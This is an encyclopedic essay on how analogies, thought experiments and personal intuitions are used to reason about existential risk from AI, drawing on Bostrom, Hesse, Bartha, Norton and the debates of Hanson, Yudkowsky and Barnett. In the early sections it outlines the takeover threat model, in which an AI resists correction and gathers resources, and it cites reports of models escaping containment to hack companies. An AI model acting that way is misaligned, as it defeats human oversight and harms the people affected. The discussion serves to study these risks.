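# Personal intuitions, analogies and thought experiments in reasoning about existential risk from AI

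## Reasoning about humanity's survival from personal experience

People who argue about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity often reason from individual experience. They ask whether a passenger would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing, or compare building very powerful AI to having risky surgery. Some writers call humanity an adolescent. Others use human minds, such as that of a mother caring for her baby, to predict how an artificial mind would behave. Philosophers have long studied these kinds of reasoning, mostly on other subjects, and much of their work applies to the debate over AI.

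### Existential risk and the case of AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly they affect each one. In his scheme, a risk to one person is "terminal" if it threatens something like death, permanent severe brain injury or a lifetime in prison. An existential risk threatens all of humankind with something equally final. Bostrom therefore explained the concept from the start by comparing it with one person's death.

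Extinction is only one of the outcomes that the definition covers. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, listed three others: humanity survives but never comes near the limits of what technology allows, gets there in a dismally flawed form, or gets there in good shape but later falls into permanent ruin. Many people use the term differently. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that writers on both sides of the AI debate used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and proposed understanding existential risk primarily as the risk of extinction. Two estimates are comparable only if they refer to the same outcome. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet surveyed 50 Nordic researchers and experts, it asked about extinction before 2050 "or a comparable permanent and serious loss of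 human control over the future", so the answers are not estimates of extinction alone. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, some respondents thought it low, and others thought that too little is known for any estimate.

According to Swoboda and colleagues, researchers who think that advanced AI poses an existential risk usually have one of two scenarios in mind. People might use AI to do harm that was previously beyond them, such as designing and releasing a lethal pathogen. Or the AI system might itself pursue goals that conflict with human survival, which is the more prominent worry in the literature. The argument for this second scenario starts with the claim that it is difficult to state exactly what we want an AI to do, so a system may pursue something else. Staying in operation and gathering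 resources will help it achieve any goal, which gives it a reason to resist correction. If AI systems also become able to improve themselves, they may reach superintelligence, meaning ability well beyond that of humans, and people would then have little chance of regaining control.

The doubters hold different positions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, and they argue that drastic measures against a superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be ordinary in that way. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose objections Alexander quotes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, rejects the idea that intelligence is a quantity that increases from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He holds that any intelligent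 system solves some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the danger of an AI takeover overblown and, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), names centralised control of AI as the biggest danger. Part of the disagreement concerns pace. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that each main claim about superintelligence combines a direction with a speed and a scale, so a critic can accept the direction and dispute the rest.

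### Why people turn to personal cases

Insurers can estimate a forty-year-old's chance of dying this year from the deaths of forty-year-olds in earlier years, but there are no comparable records for human extinction. *Red-teaming existential risk from AI* puts the past frequency of extinction at zero and concludes that any estimate of the danger from technology should start there, though it grants that the past is a limited guide. The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because no human could have recorded a different figure. Humanity has survived natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which gives some reassurance about those hazards. But Bostrom argues that this survival gives no strong grounds for optimism about threats that people are only now creating.

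Smaller events can partly substitute for a record of catastrophes. Small asteroid impacts are common enough to study, and Bostrom notes that they help scientists estimate the probability of a large one. Something similar may be possible for AI. TVW mentions reports of advanced models violating their instructions during testing and, in some cases, breaking out of containment to hack into real companies. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused losses of many sizes, from a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. Researchers can observe the smaller losses and might learn from them about the larger ones, but extrapolating is harder for AI than for asteroids. Astronomers have a measured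 distribution of impacts that connects small asteroids with large ones, whereas nobody has established a comparable relationship between incidents such as hacking and human extinction.

With no past record or accepted model to draw on, estimates of the risk vary widely. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) compares two forecasting exercises. In one, nine forecasters gave a 30.5% probability that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. In the other, 89 forecasters and experts gave a 0.38% probability that AI would cause human extinction by the end of this century. The outcomes and dates differ, so the figures do not strictly contradict each other, but the gap is still worryingly wide. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind current AI, called 10% "not unreasonable" in an interview cited in the article, and added that nobody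 really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Waiting will not settle who was right either, because nobody would be left to check a forecast of extinction that came true. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) go further and say that these probabilities come from no validated model or method and may be only guesses.

A personal risk is easier to grasp than human extinction. Few people can picture the death of everyone alive, and nobody has lived through it, but most adults have taken a flight or weighed medical advice. If asked about boarding an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing, they know at once what they would do. Comparing AI risk to such a flight turns an abstract percentage into a familiar kind of decision, and requires no theory of how AI works.

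Personal cases are attractive because nobody has experience of human extinction, but that lack of experience is also a reason to be wary of them. Bostrom argued that our intuitions about danger come from long exposure to hazards such as dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics, which have happened many times and which people learned to manage by trial and error. Nobody can learn from an extinction in that way, and he thought our collective fear response was probably ill-suited to a threat of that size. Someone who reasons from a personal case is applying habits of judgement that people formed on hazards with survivors. Some of those habits may work well enough for extinction risks, but that needs a separate argument.

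### Analogies, thought experiments and intuition pumps

An analogy compares two things to show how they are alike. In an argument by analogy, we reason from a familiar case, the source, to an unfamiliar one, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form: the source resembles the target in certain known respects, the source has some further feature, and so the target has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion does not follow with certainty. The argument may support it very well, or may show only that an idea is worth considering.

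A woman who learned to read Spanish quickly might expect to learn Portuguese quickly too, because the two languages have similar vocabulary and grammar. Spanish is the source of her analogy and Portuguese is the target. A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that bears on the conclusion, so whether a difference counts depends on what she is trying to conclude. Portuguese speakers weaken or drop many vowels, which is a serious disanalogy if she expects to follow conversations within a month, but hardly one if she only wants to read the newspaper. The same applies to comparing AI with air travel. Airline passengers usually decide for themselves whether to fly, but the people who carry most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions, the philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times. That difference matters a great deal to who may accept the risk, but has little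 to do with how likely a disaster is.

A thought experiment is an imagined case that we judge in order to learn something about a claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996), we typically picture a situation, let it run or carry out some operation in it, see what happens and draw a conclusion. The Roman poet Lucretius imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies on, there was no edge, and if it bounces back, something must lie beyond to stop it, so he concluded that space is infinite. This doesn't settle the matter, since a space can be finite and still have no edge, as a circle does. In a more everyday example, two children insist that a fair division of a cake means equal slices, and their mother asks them to imagine that one of them has had lunch and the other has eaten nothing since yesterday. If they now hesitate,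 they have learned something about their rule from an imagined case.

The cake story is a thought experiment that tests a general claim against an invented case. It is not an analogy, because it does not infer that one thing has a feature from the fact that a similar thing has it. Thought experiments and analogies are often combined. In the aircraft question, people first judge an imagined flight and then apply that judgement by analogy to humanity and AI. This reasoning can fail because people misjudge the flight, or because a correct judgement about the flight does not transfer to AI.

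"Intuition pump" is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for a thought experiment built to draw out a particular intuitive judgement. As he recalls in *Intuition Pumps* (Brockman, 1996), he first used the term to criticise John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. Searle took the story to show that running a program does not amount to understanding. Dennett replied that it was not a proper argument, only a story that makes people feel they have seen the point. In a 1980 passage reprinted in *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, he described an intuition pump as typically "a persuader or pedagogical tool" rather than a means of discovery. He did not intend the term as a dismissal, however, and he later wrote that some intuition pumps are excellent and only a few downright deceptive. In *An Introduction to Intuition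 Pumps*, he compares them to Aesop's fables, which also have a moral.

A father who wants his daughter to wear a cycle helmet might say, "Imagine the hospital ringing me tonight." He has chosen the details to get one reaction, whereas the mother with the cake could have accepted either answer from her children. The two stories differ in purpose and design, so a listener cannot always tell from the wording alone which kind she is hearing. The father may well be right about helmets, but his story contains no information about how often cyclists crash or how much protection a helmet gives.

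### Two inferences and three kinds of conclusion

Comparisons between personal life and the fate of humanity involve two different inferences, which people often confuse. One draws conclusions about humanity from what is true of a single person. People use it to argue about how much risk humanity should accept, as in the aircraft and surgery comparisons, and about how mature humanity is, as when someone calls it an adolescent. Its weakness is that billions of people with separate lives, conflicting interests and many governments may not resemble one person making a decision.

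The other inference uses human minds to predict what an AI will want and do. The number of people involved makes no difference here. Someone who argues that an AI will care for people as a mother cares for her baby needs to show that whatever produces the mother's behaviour, or something that works in a similar way, will also be present in a system with a very different origin. A reader can consistently accept one inference and reject the other, for example by agreeing that humanity should be as careful as a sensible passenger while thinking that human affection does not help predict how a machine will act.

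The two also occur together in a single argument. The aircraft question includes a 10% figure, but nothing in the story supports it. The support has to come from elsewhere, and part of it may well be a view about what AI systems will want. If that view is based on human minds, an objection to reasoning from human minds to artificial ones can weaken the aircraft argument, even though the argument doesn't mention minds.

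People draw conclusions about how probable a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and what should be done. What should be done depends on the first two, and also on the drawbacks of the alternatives and who has the right to choose. A story may support a conclusion about one of these and have no bearing on the others.

The comparison with a mother and her baby, if it succeeds, is evidence about how likely a powerful AI would be to protect people, but not about how bad things would be if it did not. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in a passage Bostrom quotes, compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit held that the difference between the second and third outcomes is far greater than the difference between the first and second, because killing everyone also destroys the whole human future. His case gives no reason to think either war is likely.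 The aircraft question may show that nobody should accept a 10% chance of disaster for an ordinary benefit, but it leaves open whether the chance is 10%.

People who agree on the probability of extinction may still have reason to act differently. The Irish Times asks why anyone should pay into a pension if AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone by 2030. A saver who accepts a figure of 10% still has good reason to keep paying, because there is a 90% chance that this won't happen and cancelling her pension would not change the odds. A government that accepts the same figure may be able to reduce the risk, and could reasonably treat it as an emergency.

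## When an argument by analogy supports its conclusion

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that it was "not unreasonable" to think that other planets support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, get light from it and turn on their axes, and several of them have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as an example of an analogy that may provide only very weak support for its conclusion. The example is convenient for testing theories of analogy because astronomers have since learned so much about the planets.

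In Reid's argument, the Earth (P) and a planet such as Mars (Q) share the features a, b and c, and P also has the feature x, in this case life, so Q probably has x. But x could be any feature of the Earth. The Earth has penguins, so anyone who accepts all arguments of this form must also accept that Mars probably has penguins.

Counting similarities does not show how strongly an analogy supports its conclusion. John Stuart Mill held that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the probability is 0.9 that they agree in any further one. He applied this only where we know both things well, and he dismissed Reid's argument about the planets because so much about them was unknown. But even for things we know well, there is no agreed way to count properties. "Orbits the sun" is one similarity, or three if we separately list that a planet has a year, follows a closed path and is pulled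 by the sun's gravity. People who propose an analogy also choose which properties to mention, so their list is not a random sample.

Scientists have made serious mistakes with arguments by analogy. The philosopher John Norton gives several examples in *The Material Theory of Induction*. The dark hollows on the moon looked like seas but held no water. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid would, and physicists wrongly inferred that it was a substance that is never created or destroyed. Norton points out that we usually recognise a "false analogy" only because we already know the facts of the case. Textbook warnings against false analogies would therefore have been little use to a physicist in 1800 who was wondering about heat.

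### Hesse's table and the causal link

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed setting the two cases side by side in a table of similarities, differences and unknowns. For Reid's argument, with present knowledge of Mars, it might look like this:

| Feature | Earth | Mars | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbits the sun and gets light from it | Yes | Yes | Similarity |
| Turns on its axis | Yes | Yes | Similarity |
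| Has at least one moon | Yes | Yes | Similarity |
| Has lasting liquid water on its surface | Yes | No | Difference |
| Has liquid water deep underground | Yes | Not settled | Unknown |
| Supports life | Yes | Not settled | The conclusion at issue |

Each row compares the two planets, but Hesse's most important condition concerns how the features within the Earth's column relate to one another. The shared features must be causally connected to x, and there must be no strong reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. She also required some observable similarities, and she rejected an analogy if the target lacked something essential to the causal connection.

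Reid's list looks much shorter under these conditions. Sunlight has an obvious causal connection with life, since plants live on it, but the connection between life and having a moon is doubtful. Nothing on the list explains why a planet would have penguins in particular, so the list doesn't support the conclusion that other planets have them. Mars's lack of surface water counts heavily against life on its surface today.

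Hesse used a similar example, asking when we could argue from the presence of people on Earth to their presence elsewhere. She wrote that the argument is stronger for Venus than for the moon, because Venus is more like the Earth, but that it is weak or invalid if the differences tend to prevent people from living there. The surface of Venus is hot enough to melt lead, and this difference outweighs any number of similarities.

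Hesse's conditions are too strict in some cases. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the electrical fluid, so he suggested that it might attract lightning too, and called for an experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his suggestion was reasonable even though he knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and the attraction to pointed metal. Hesse's causal condition would also rule out every analogy in mathematics, because mathematical properties don't cause one another.

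### Bartha's articulation model

The philosopher Paul Bartha keeps Hesse's table but allows connections other than causal ones, such as a mathematical proof or a strong statistical pattern. In his "articulation model", someone who proposes an analogy must first explain how the features of the source lead to x. The features this explanation depends on are the critical factors. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, then requires that we know the target has at least one critical factor and don't know of any that it lacks.

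Suppose an astronomer of Reid's time had explained life on Earth by sunlight, warmth and water. Moons would then be irrelevant to the analogy between Earth and Mars. The astronomer knew that sunlight reaches Mars and did not know that its surface has no lasting water, so the analogy supported the conclusion that Mars has life. Today it no longer supports that conclusion for the present surface, but it is stronger for the distant past. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes another analogy, between Mars and the frozen lakes of Antarctica, where scientists have found microbes. Mars resembles those lakes more closely now than it did in ancient times, because it is freezing. But cold makes life harder, and Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so life is more plausible on ancient Mars despite the weaker resemblance.

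An argument that passes Bartha's test supports the modest conclusion that x is a serious possibility and worth investigating. Reid claimed little more than that. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found his argument "suggestive" for this reason, although Mill had rejected it.

An analogy passes this test more easily when we know little about the target, because we then know of few critical factors that the target lacks. Nobody has examined a superintelligent system, so several analogies for one may pass even if they lead to opposite conclusions. Passing shows only that a conclusion deserves a closer look.

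### Norton's objection and Bartha's reply

Norton thinks an analogy supports a conclusion when some particular fact covers both cases. He calls this the "fact of analogy", and we have to investigate the world to find out whether it holds. He thinks it is a mistake to search for a general test, because every set of rules so far leaves some crucial step to intuition, and adding more rules only creates new gaps.

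Norton's clearest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw bright points appear in the dark part of the moon, grow, and join the advancing edge of sunlight. On Earth, the sun lights mountain peaks before the plains below them in the same way. Norton says the argument depends on the fact that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows on both bodies, although it looks like an ordinary argument from similarity. With that fact and some geometry, Galileo could calculate that the highest mountains rose about four miles. A person's head turning towards a lantern, with the tip of the nose lit first, would have served as well as the Earth for the comparison.

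For Reid's argument, the corresponding fact would be something like "planets with sunlight, rotation and moons generally develop life". Reid did not know any such fact, and nobody does today, because Earth is the only inhabited planet we know of. On Norton's view, the similarities therefore do not justify the conclusion. To justify it, we would need to learn how life begins and what conditions on Mars are like, and better rules for arguing by analogy would not help.

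Bartha agrees that no universal formula exists and that Norton is right about Galileo. But he objects that scientists often reason by analogy before they know of any fact that covers both cases, in order to find one. In the nineteenth century, some physicists compared the separate colours of light that hydrogen gives off with the separate notes of a tuning fork. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, but the idea led them to look for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They turned out to be wrong, but Bartha argues that the idea was still reasonable to investigate and that Norton's account cannot explain why. He grants that when an analogy succeeds, researchers nearly always find a unifying fact eventually.

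I.e., the two accounts fit different stages of an inquiry.

Bartha's standard suits someone deciding what to investigate, but someone who wants others to believe a prediction, or to make large sacrifices because of it, should meet a standard closer to Norton's.

### Four jobs for an analogy

How good an analogy has to be depends on its purpose. People use analogies to explain ideas, suggest hypotheses, refute general claims and support predictions.

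A teacher may explain electric current by comparing it with water in a pipe, where voltage corresponds to pressure. The pupils need to be familiar with water pipes, and the comparison has to be accurate on the point she is explaining. The teacher already has other grounds for what she says about electricity, so the comparison does not have to be evidence for it. If a pupil concludes that current will leak out of a cut wire, she can correct him.

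An analogy that suggests a hypothesis needs a plausible connection and, ideally, some way of checking the result. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds structurally similar to morphine, hoping they would relieve spasms. One of them made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had been known to do. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people confirmed it. The curled tails were a good reason to run these tests, which were still needed before giving the drug to patients.

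One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. If someone says that a computer program can only do what its programmer intended, any software bug is a counterexample. The bug need not resemble advanced AI in any other way. But the counterexample has to be a real case of what the claim rules out. An invented case can refute only a claim about what is possible. The bug also does not show that advanced AI will do anything dangerous.

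An analogy needs the most support when it is used to make predictions. Engineers can predict stresses in a planned structure by measuring water flowing through a system of pipes, because the same equations govern both. Where no shared equations are available, researchers have to test how far the likeness extends. In the 1930s physicists compared the atomic nucleus with a drop of liquid. Norton describes how two later authors, John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf, listed the similarities and differences and suspected that the likeness was superficial. They compared the model's predictions with measurements instead of weighing one list against the other. The model did badly on the energy levels of nuclei but well on the point at which a nucleus becomes liable to split, which nobody could have learned from the lists.

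Listeners can easily mistake an analogy offered for one of these purposes for one offered for another. For example, a speaker might use a comparison to explain what she means by a dangerous AI, and her listeners might come away thinking they have heard evidence that AI will be dangerous.

### The dispute over analogies in the AI debate

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how suddenly AI might transform the world. Hanson compared its arrival with the jumps in economic growth that came with farming and later industry. Yudkowsky thought such comparisons superficial. He argued that human brains had stayed much the same throughout that history, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would be improving the intelligence that produces inventions.

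Hanson answered that he was using abstractions, not analogies. An abstraction keeps a few important details of a case and ignores the rest, as when economists apply one theory of supply and demand to both wheat and haircuts. He preferred abstractions that researchers had already tested on many familiar cases, and he thought that Yudkowsky's ideas about self-improvement had not been tested in this way. In a passage quoted in *Analogy bank for AI safety*, he says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that people should "vet your abstractions more".

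Yudkowsky and Hanson both accepted that surface resemblance is not enough. In Bartha's terms, Yudkowsky had pointed to a critical factor that differs between past growth and growth driven by AI. Hanson could reply that nobody had shown how much the difference matters. That depends on what limits economic growth or research progress, and neither the history of farming nor the idea of a self-improving machine is enough on its own to answer the question.

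In 2024, AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued more broadly against most AI risk analogies. One of his examples compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear its keeper's face off as an adult. Barnett asked why the animal should be a chimpanzee when it could equally be a golden retriever. He accepted that the chimpanzee shows a well-treated creature might turn out to be dangerous, but denied that it shows this is likely for AI. He suspected that people choose the chimpanzee for the feeling it evokes. He raised a similar objection to comparisons with human evolution, because he thought learning within one human lifetime was an equally good analogy.

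Barnett thought analogies were useful for explaining an idea, and allowed that they could support a prediction if someone collected all the relevant cases and not only the convenient ones. He also thought that people worried about AI apply a double standard, because they readily explain why it is unlike Google Maps, whose behaviour programmers wrote line by line, but do not examine their own comparisons as strictly.

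Some of Barnett's critics replied that he had chosen an unrepresentative animal, since people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, and doing so took a long time. Barnett answered that nobody breeds chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas developers select AI systems for it during training, so training is more like breeding dogs than taking in a wild animal. This exchange was more useful than the original comparison because each side had to say which feature of the animals mattered and why. It left the main question open, since breeders can watch how dogs behave over many generations, and developers may not get as many chances with a system more capable than they are.

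Other critics defended analogies in general. Barnett had described future AIs as "born directly into our society", and one reader objected that this wording invites us to think of them as children, whereas an open comparison at least lets everyone see the assumption and dispute it. Barnett replied that he had labelled the passage as a deliberately evocative picture, not an argument. Another critic said we should judge the point someone is making, not the thing chosen for the comparison. For example, physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields with shaking strings, and sensible readers don't object that the two are very different. Several people doubted that anyone could reason about a system that does not exist yet without comparing it with something that does.

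The retriever example is a good response to anyone who offers the chimpanzee as evidence that AI will probably turn on people, but not to someone who uses the chimpanzee only to refute the claim that kind treatment always produces a safe adult. A single counterexample refutes that claim, however many gentle dogs there are. In either case, the suggestion in the replies to present an analogy together with a plausible rival and explain why one fits better seems sensible.

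*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses parables to introduce many of its claims. In one, intelligent birds care deeply about having the correct number of stones in a nest, and the correct numbers happen to be prime. The birds find it hard to believe that other intelligent creatures might not care. The story challenges the idea that any sufficiently intelligent being would come to value what humans value. Because the birds are invented, the story can show only that intelligence might go with very strange values. It provides no evidence about how often it would, or about which values training is likely to produce.

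Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that those who fear AI have no standard argument to respond to and no single text that unites them. They treat Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to such a text, and object that it relies on parables and theory where a reader would expect evidence. One reader objected to the demand that only empirical evidence should count. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue directly that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and that training a system to behave well does not determine what it will want. Pointing out that the birds in a parable are fictional does not answer these claims. But the claims are about how real training works, so it is fair to ask for evidence from real systems, which more parables would not supply.

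### Whether a stated reason makes the analogy unnecessary

If an analogy works only because of some underlying reason, it may seem that we could state the reason and drop the analogy. In Aristotle's example, the Thebans' war against their neighbours, the Phocians, was an evil, so a war between Athens and neighbouring Thebes would be an evil too. The two cases are linked by the general claim that it is an evil to fight one's neighbours. Once we accept that claim, we can apply it directly to Athens without mentioning the Phocians.

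They do matter if their war is our reason for believing the general claim. Deleting the example would then remove our evidence. One war is weak evidence for a claim about all neighbours, so anyone who doubts the claim will want to know what else supports it.

In other cases we know which features determine the answer but not what the answer is. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of used cars. Suppose a car's value to a certain buyer depends entirely on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. We can't work out what any car is worth to him from this alone. But if we know what he would pay for one car, we know what he would pay for another that matches it on all six points. We need the first car to draw this conclusion, even though we already know every feature that matters.

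Sometimes nobody can yet state why the similarity supports the conclusion. Researchers test drugs on animals without knowing every property that might affect the result, partly to discover reactions that no theory predicted. If they first had to explain fully why the results would apply to humans, they would have little need for the test.

We can do without an analogy only when we can state the reason behind it, support that reason independently, and apply it to the target without learning more about the source. It is still worth trying to restate an argument about AI without its animal comparison. The reason behind the chimpanzee analogy might be that early treatment does not reliably control adult behaviour when a creature has strong dispositions of its own. To apply this to AI, we would need to know whether training leaves a system with hidden dispositions and whether they would emerge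 as it became more capable. Researchers can look for such dispositions in AI systems, and would learn very little about either question from further study of chimpanzees.

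## What an imagined case can show, and how stable the intuitions are

An analogy usually starts from a real case that people can investigate further. A thought experiment may start from only a description, yet people sometimes finish one convinced that they have learned something new. Philosophers disagree about where such knowledge could come from, and their answers affect how much we should trust an imagined case about human extinction.

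### Arguments in disguise, or something more

In *On Thought Experiments*, Norton (2004) argues that a thought experiment in science is an ordinary argument in the form of a story. Its premises, stated or not, come from experience, and we use logic to draw the conclusion from them. On his view, the vivid details may help to persuade people, but they add no evidence.

One of his examples concerns Einstein's special theory of relativity, which implies that a moving object is shorter along its direction of motion. In the example, a rod cut out of a metal plate exactly fits the slot it leaves behind. The rod then flies towards the slot at an angle, staying parallel to the slot. For someone sitting on the plate, the rod is moving, so it is shorter than the slot and passes through. For someone riding on the rod, the slot is moving, so the slot is shorter and the rod cannot pass. They cannot both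 be right, so the obvious conclusion is that moving objects don't really shrink.

That conclusion is false. The story assumes that the rod and the slot are parallel for both observers, but according to the theory they are tilted for the person on the rod, which lets the rod through. Norton finds the mistake by writing the story as numbered premises and checking each one. He notes that the picture almost irresistibly leads people to look for the mistake in the wrong place. His main argument for his view is that since we can use thought experiments reliably even though some fail, good ones must have some recognisable feature that makes them good. He thinks this feature is a sound form of argument.

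James Robert Brown thinks that a few thought experiments can also teach us about nature without any new observation. His favourite, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, is Galileo's refutation of Aristotle, who held that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. If a musket ball is tied to a cannonball, the pair is heavier than the cannonball alone, so it should fall faster. But the slower musket ball should also hold the cannonball back, so the pair should fall more slowly. The contradiction disappears if everything falls at the same speed. Galileo could not have learned this from logic alone, because objects might have fallen at speeds that depended on their colour. That would have produced no contradiction, since two red balls tied together are no redder than one. Brown compares Galileo's insight to the way some philosophers of mathematics think we perceive abstract objects.

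The colour example seems to count in Norton's favour, since it shows that the reasoning depends on a premise about how weights add up. Brown also points out that a cannonball dropped from a real tower lands before a musket ball. Galileo's conclusion holds only in a vacuum, so his argument needs a further premise that nothing except weight could affect how fast things fall.

Tamar Gendler takes a position between the two. In *Thought Experiments Rethought—and Reperceived* (2004), she argues that picturing a scene can produce a justified new belief, somewhat as looking at the scene would. A furniture remover can often tell whether a sofa will go round the bend in a staircase by picturing it, even though he could not state the premises he is relying on. In *Philosophical thought experiments, intuitions, and cognitive equilibrium* (2007), she adds that a concrete case can prompt responses that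 an abstract description of the same content does not.

Norton asks in reply how we could know when this extra power is working properly. The furniture remover can know because he has often tried real staircases and found out when he had misjudged them. Nobody has had such practice with extinctions, so even on Gendler's view we have little reason to trust a mental picture of one to show what would happen.

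Norton's thesis is about science, but his method of writing out the premises is useful in ethics too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by Judith Thomson in which you wake to find that music lovers have connected you to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless he can use your body for nine months. Most people judge that you may disconnect him. Thomson concluded that a right to life does not include a right to whatever one needs to stay alive. The judgement about the violinist is a premise of this argument. If that judgement changes with trivial details of the story, the argument is weak even if its logic is valid.

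### Changing one detail at a time

Dennett recommends changing the details of a story to see whether we still have the same intuition. Times Higher Education's *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking, by Daniel C. Dennett* reports that he follows his collaborator Douglas Hofstadter in treating these details as knobs to turn. According to *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, a well-made intuition pump should not be too sensitive to changes that look irrelevant.

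Dennett's favourite example of a thought experiment that fails is Searle's Chinese room. Most people picture one man with a rulebook and feel sure that nothing in the room understands Chinese. But a program that could hold a real conversation would be enormously complicated, so we should imagine billions of operations instead. Dennett argues that anyone who then has no idea whether the whole system understands has conceded that the original judgement came from imagining too simple a case.

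Dennett also varied Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When Jackson's Mary first sees a red tomato, she seems to learn something, so there seems to be more to know than the physical facts. Dennett hands her a bright blue banana instead. His Mary notices the trick at once, because someone who really knew everything physical about colour would know how yellow things would affect her. His version doesn't prove that Mary learns nothing, but it makes the intuition that she learns something harder to treat as obvious.

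Testing an intuition by changing the details of a case requires a view about which details matter. If changing a victim's name changes the judgement, something has probably gone wrong, but if changing the number of victims changes it, we may have learned what the judgement depends on. The same test works on analogies for AI, such as the story of an eight-year-old heir who must hire an adult to run a company.

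Some stories also leave out too much for anyone to judge them. The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes made this complaint about stories in which people split in two like amoebas, because we know nothing about the world in which that happens. Extinction stories often have the same problem. "A war kills nearly everyone" leaves open whether the survivors can grow food, and readers who assume that they can't are judging a different case from readers who assume that they will rebuild.

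### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones have mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball. We cannot un-invent a technology, so our strategy is to hope that the urn contains no black ball.

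Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. In his "easy nukes" case, Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could hardly ban all three, and it would take only a few people in each country to destroy its cities.

The hypothesis is more precise than the image. It holds that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless humanity leaves its present condition, in which states have limited ability to prevent crime, there is no effective world government, and people have very varied motives. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting more than a decade, so it includes disasters far short of extinction.

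Easy nukes is a good answer to someone who says that humanity could always manage whatever it invents. Before physicists understood nuclear fission, nobody could have ruled the case out, and humanity was lucky that the bomb turned out to be difficult to make. But the laws of physics do rule it out, so the case shows only that a black ball was possible as far as anyone knew at the time, not that the real urn contains one. In Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, Bostrom and his co-author say it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though they think it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

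The urn can easily suggest more than this. One commenter in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, an online discussion, objected that drawing ball after ball makes disaster look inevitable, but granted that Bostrom does not say it is. The impression comes from assuming that every draw carries the same risk. If each new technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a black ball, the chance of drawing none in *n* draws is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 37% after 1,000 draws and less than 1% after 5,000. But if the chance starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves with every draw, the total chance of drawing a black ball stays below 0.2%, however many draws we make. The urn gives no reason to prefer either assumption. It also leaves out people's ability to choose what to develop first and to prepare defences.

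We have not drawn a black ball so far, which is some evidence about what the urn contains, because most disasters that meet Bostrom's definition would leave many survivors to remember them. How much we can learn from this record about future technologies depends on how closely they resemble past ones.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The urn is about how a catastrophe might happen. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit considered how bad one would be by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, but he expected most people to disagree.

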